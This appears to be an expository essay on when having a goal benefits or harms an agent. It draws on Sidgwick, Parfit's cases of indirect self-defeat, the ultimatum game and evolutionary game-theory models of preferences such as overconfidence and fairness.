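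Pettigrew himself raises a further objection, that the advice may depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. He imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he learns about her, he comes to love whichever temperament he thinks she has and to dislike the idea of the other. If he describes the outcome as being Sophie's parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he separates the two temperaments, adopting scores 0. But this result in the 2018 manuscript depends on the possibility that he becomes certain Sophie is an extrovert when she is an introvert. If his later beliefs are as reliable as he takes them to be, adopting also scores 2 under the detailed description.

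The objection can still arise in other cases, for instance if his values change along with facts about Sophie that he has not discovered. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Someone deciding whether to take up chess would then have to know what he might come to care about as a player, which is hard to find out before he starts.

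## Having a goal versus acting on it

Having a goal can be good for an agent when acting on it is bad, or the reverse, because a goal can affect how the agent feels, how well it performs and how other people treat it, as well as what it does. Sidgwick observes in *Methods of Ethics* that an ordinary player has no desire for victory before a game begins. He wants the excitement of the struggle, but he gets the full excitement only if he comes to care about winning while he plays. A chess player's desire to win can therefore do him good even when he loses.

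### Goals that get in their own way

Sidgwick uses the example to explain what he calls the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that a desire for pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant. A player who keeps checking how much he is enjoying the game never becomes absorbed in it, so he enjoys it less. Sidgwick finds the same pattern in study, art and business, but hardly any sign of it in passive pleasures of the senses. A glutton who thinks constantly about the pleasure of eating, for example, can still have an excellent appetite.

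Later in the book, Sidgwick denies that the pursuit of pleasure has to fail. He calls it "practically self-limiting", meaning that a sensible hedonist will put pleasure out of mind for a while and become interested in something else. People can't usually create a desire by an effort of will, but they can often become interested in an end by working towards it. Sidgwick thinks this is easy, because people forget their original aims all the time without trying. He admits that some people find a special joy in complete self-sacrifice, which a man whose ruling aim is his own happiness cannot have, but he considers this joy too rare to be an important objection.

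A goal that lowers its own satisfaction is the clearest case of a goal that can be bad for an agent without the standard being circular. In the chess example, the verdict was favourable if the total included the tested goal and unfavourable if it didn't. Including a self-defeating goal makes the verdict worse, so no one can object that we ignored what the goal achieves.

Even so, the agent may not be worse off overall. Suppose that a man who plays for fun wins half his games, but that if he badly wants to win, he gets nervous and wins only 40%. If the weight of winning is w, the desire to win costs him 0.1w. The effect on his other goals determines the rest:

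- If none of his other goals does better, he is worse off whatever positive weights we use.
- If some do better and others do worse, he is still worse off as long as they lose in total. To calculate that total we need weights for the other goals, but not for winning.
- If the other goals gain 0.2 in total, perhaps because he learns to concentrate, the net value is 0.2 − 0.1w. The desire to win is then a gain if w is below 2 and a loss if w is above 2.

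In the last case, the more winning matters to him, the more reason he has not to want it. If he achieves less of his other goals overall, he is worse off by both the goals he had before he cared about winning and the goals he has afterwards. A new goal never made a perfect planner worse off by both sets of goals when his options stayed the same, but here the desire itself reduces what he can achieve.

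The calculation assumes that a win does him as much good when he doesn't care about winning as when he does. That is doubtful because, as Sidgwick says, victory means little to a player until he wants it. The argument is more convincing for goals such as sleep, health and happiness, which seem to do people good whether or not they aim at them.

### Kate and her books

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks what such cases mean for the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. He calls a theory indirectly individually self-defeating when a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives him achieves them less well on the whole. This can happen through incompetence, as when a thief steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and is often wrong. Parfit sets cases of incompetence aside because the fault lies with the thief. He is more interested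 in "never self-denying" people, who never do what would be worse for them but would still be better off with a different disposition.

In Adams's (1989) summary of Parfit's distinction, a theory is directly self-defeating when the bad result comes from actually doing what it recommends. A single agent with one fixed aim can't achieve that aim less well by doing whatever achieves it best. But several agents can defeat one another's aims by each doing what best achieves their own. The students' valuations suggest that TikTok users do this when they all keep their accounts.

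Parfit illustrates indirect self-defeat with Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire makes her work rewarding, and without it she would be bored. But it also leads her to work so hard that she sometimes collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a while. If she worked less, her books would be only slightly worse and she would be happier. Parfit assumes here that happiness is the measure of welfare. The numbers in the table are invented.

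| Kate's desire to write good books | How hard she works | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | To exhaustion | 7 |
| Strong | Moderately | 10 |
| Weak | Moderately | 2 |

Having the strong desire instead of the weak one raises Kate's welfare by 5, even though the overwork it causes lowers it by 3. A friend who tells her that her ambition is bad for her is wrong, but would be right to say so of the overwork.

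The friend might say that Kate should keep her desire but work moderately. Kate can reply that nobody is stopping her, but that she would work moderately only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. This reply assumes that people's desires determine what they do. Parfit gives her a different reply if she could sometimes stop by force of will. She then says that stopping would be very hard, and that making it easier would mean weakening a desire she is better off having. Kate might also get the outcome in the best row of the table if an editor took away her manuscript at ten every night, much as the chess club closed after an hour.

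Whether Kate's overwork is against her interests also depends on the welfare measure. On the desire theory, it may be good for her, because it serves her strongest desire. Parfit accepts this and uses a different example for people who are not hedonists.

Parfit argues that acting on a motive can be a mistake even if the motive is worth having. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all whether or not he gets the gold, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly very irrational. He then tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can gain nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, and he might hurt himself or the children. In the same way,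 a goal may be good for an agent overall even if some of the acts it leads to are bad for the agent.

### When other people can see the goal

Parfit calls the robbery case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the advantages of committing oneself in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The drug helps because the robber can see that the man has become irrational. In Parfit's example for people who are not hedonists, the loss also depends on what someone else can see. A driver whose car has broken down in the desert at midnight promises a stranger a large reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and he can't lie convincingly. Because he is never self-denying, he would not pay once he was home. The stranger can tell, and leaves him there for the night.

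The driver would have been better off if he had been disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him. He can't solve the problem by deciding on the spot to pay, because he knows he would not carry it out.

The ultimatum game shows how much can depend on whether other people know an agent's goal. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if he rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, offers must be whole units of at least 1, and money is the welfare measure. A responder who wants only money accepts 1, so a proposer who wants only money offers 1. Another responder wants fair treatment and rejects any offer below 4.

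| Responder | If the proposer can see the responder's goals | If the proposer cannot see them and offers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects offers below 4 | 4 | 0 |

The desire for fair treatment therefore gains the responder 3 or loses him 1, depending on whether the proposer can see it. If the proposer sees it, he offers 4 and the responder accepts, as anyone who wanted only money would. The responder gains from having the goal without rejecting an offer. If the proposer does not see it, he offers 1, and the responder loses that 1 by acting on the goal and refusing.

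If the proposer sees the goal with probability p and otherwise offers 1, a responder with the goal gets 4p on average. He does better than a responder without it if p is above one quarter.

A proposer who cannot see a responder's goals may still know how common they are. If a share s of responders reject low offers, an offer of 1 earns the proposer an average of 9(1 − s), while an offer of 4 always earns him 6, so he offers 4 when s is above one third. A responder who insists on fairness then gets 4 even if nobody recognises him, but so does a responder who would have accepted 1. All responders benefit from how common the goal is, and those who have it do no better than those who don't.

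A responder would do at least as well by only appearing to insist on fairness, since he could then still accept a low offer if the proposer wasn't convinced. Parfit similarly notes that a person may do best by seeming trustworthy but breaking his promises whenever he can do so secretly. Parfit excludes this possibility by supposing that everyone is transparent, and he suggests that cheap and accurate lie detectors might bring people closer to being so.

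The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 and 1988 that emotions can serve as commitments because they are hard to fake. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) summarises his argument. A person who lies may blush, which gives others credible information about his character. Fear and anger cause automatic changes in breathing, muscle tension and adrenaline, which help people react quickly to danger. Someone who could consciously control these changes might lie without giving himself away, but he would react more slowly to a predator or an enemy. In the ultimatum game, a responder who gets angry at low offers may receive better ones if the proposer can see his temper before making an offer.

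### Which goals survive selection

Economists have asked whether goals like these would last in a population where successful types become more common. Heifetz and colleagues distinguish what a player gets from what the player tries to maximise:

perceived payoff = true payoff + disposition

A player may have a disposition such as altruism, spite, concern for status or overconfidence, to any degree or not at all. Players choose according to their perceived payoffs and reach a Nash equilibrium, but their true payoffs determine which types spread.

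Heifetz and colleagues prove that, in almost every game of the kind they study and for almost every disposition, some degree of the disposition gives a player a higher true payoff than having none, at least against an opponent who has none. They conclude, as does the journal version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), that selection will not produce a population that simply maximises true payoff.

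The proof separates two effects of a slight disposition. The disposition moves the player's own behaviour a little away from the best choice, which barely lowers the player's payoff, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill loses hardly any height. It also changes what the opponent does, and in almost every game this affects the player's payoff much more. If a small amount of the disposition makes the opponent's response worse for the player, a small amount of its opposite makes the response better. In some games, therefore, the beneficial disposition is spite rather than kindness.

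One of their examples concerns two rivals who each choose how much effort to make. With one choice of numbers, each rival's true payoff is:

(19 − own effort − half the rival's effort) × own effort

An overconfident player overestimates the return on each unit of effort by 1. If neither player is overconfident, each chooses an effort of 7.60. If one becomes overconfident and the other knows it, the overconfident player raises his effort to 8.13 and his rival reduces hers to 7.47. His extra effort would have lowered his payoff by 0.28 if she had not reacted, but her reaction raises it by 0.54, so he gains 0.26. The table gives the player's own true payoff.

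| | Accurate rival | Overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate player | 57.76 | 55.75 |
| Overconfident player | 58.02 | 56.00 |

Each player does better by being overconfident, whatever the other is like, but both do worse when both are overconfident (56.00 each) than when neither is (57.76 each). With these numbers, selection leads the whole population to exactly this degree of overconfidence.

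This result depends on how often players recognise each other's dispositions. If they do so in only half of their encounters, the degree of overconfidence that survives falls from 1 to about 0.50, and if they never do, it falls to zero. Heifetz and colleagues also let players fake their dispositions, which reduces their payoff by an amount that rises with the square of the difference between appearance and reality. Faking weakens overconfidence but does not eliminate it. If a difference of 1 reduces payoff by 1 unit, players end up with an overconfidence of 0.80 but appear to have slightly more than 1.

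The general theorem requires choices that can vary by small amounts, so it does not cover the ultimatum example. A slight dislike of unfairness would not make a responder reject 1 unit, so the proposer would have no reason to offer more. The theorem also assumes that players respond to each other's actual preferences, because they can see those preferences or have learned over several rounds what to expect. Heifetz and colleagues do not have an equally general result for games in which players see each other's preferences imperfectly. These games tend to have many equilibria, and a disposition might help a player in one and hurt in another.

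In *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) study games with a limited number of actions and allow any preferences to arise. They find that if players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give all players a higher true payoff if they all followed it. Suppose that two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but each would always gain by defecting. Newcomers who cooperate only with one another can then invade a population of defectors, because they get 1 against a defector, like everyone else, but 3 with each other. No such newcomers can appear in the overconfidence example, because it allows only different degrees of one disposition.

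If players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must instead be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs. Players may still have unusual goals, but players who cared only about true payoff could have reached the same outcome. Every strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed strategy alone would get a lower payoff, is stable in this case.

Between these extremes, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that some strict equilibria stop being stable if players have even a very small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that this depends on how revealing the signal is. All strict equilibria are stable if the signals are almost uninformative, however often players receive them. A rare but clear signal may therefore affect which goals survive when a frequent but faint one would not.

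### Payoffs as a measure of interests

In these models, the economist specifies the true payoff before asking what the player wants, so the models are not circular. Satisfying a taste for fairness does not itself count toward the payoff, and having that taste may raise or lower it. It is less clear that the payoff is the agent's own standard.

Fitness does not seem to be a measure of an agent's interests. Heifetz and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies whether successful types have more descendants, attract more imitators or take part in more economic activity. An agent need not care about any of these, and few people would say that a couple acts against its own interests merely by deciding to have no children. Selection also favors types that do better than others, even if everyone does badly. The overconfident population has a lower payoff than an accurate one would, so even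 if fitness is what matters, the survival of a goal does not show that it is good for the people who have it.

Money has a better claim to count among a person's interests, because it is a means to most of the things people want. Feinberg counted health among people's interests for a similar reason. But Parfit remarks that being rich is an ultimate aim only for misers. A responder who refuses 1 unit gives up whatever it would have bought him, and he may care more about not accepting an insult. If we count only money, his refusal is against his interests, but if we also count his desire for fairness, we again have to decide how much weight to give the tested goal.

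Money is easier to defend as the standard for a firm whose owners set it up to make a profit, because we don't need to ask whether the firm finds anything appealing. Such a firm might benefit if competitors know it is determined to match any price cut, even though it would lose money each time it had to do so.

For a person, we could replace money with another measure that does not depend on whether he has the goal, such as how he feels. Suppose that the responder enjoys each unit of money equally, and that a low offer makes him angry enough to cancel the pleasure of 2 units. If the proposer sees the responder's desire for fairness, the responder still gains 3, because he receives no low offer. If the proposer does not see it, the responder loses 3 instead of 1, because he is angry as well as without the money. By this measure, he is better off with the goal only if proposers see it more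 than half the time.
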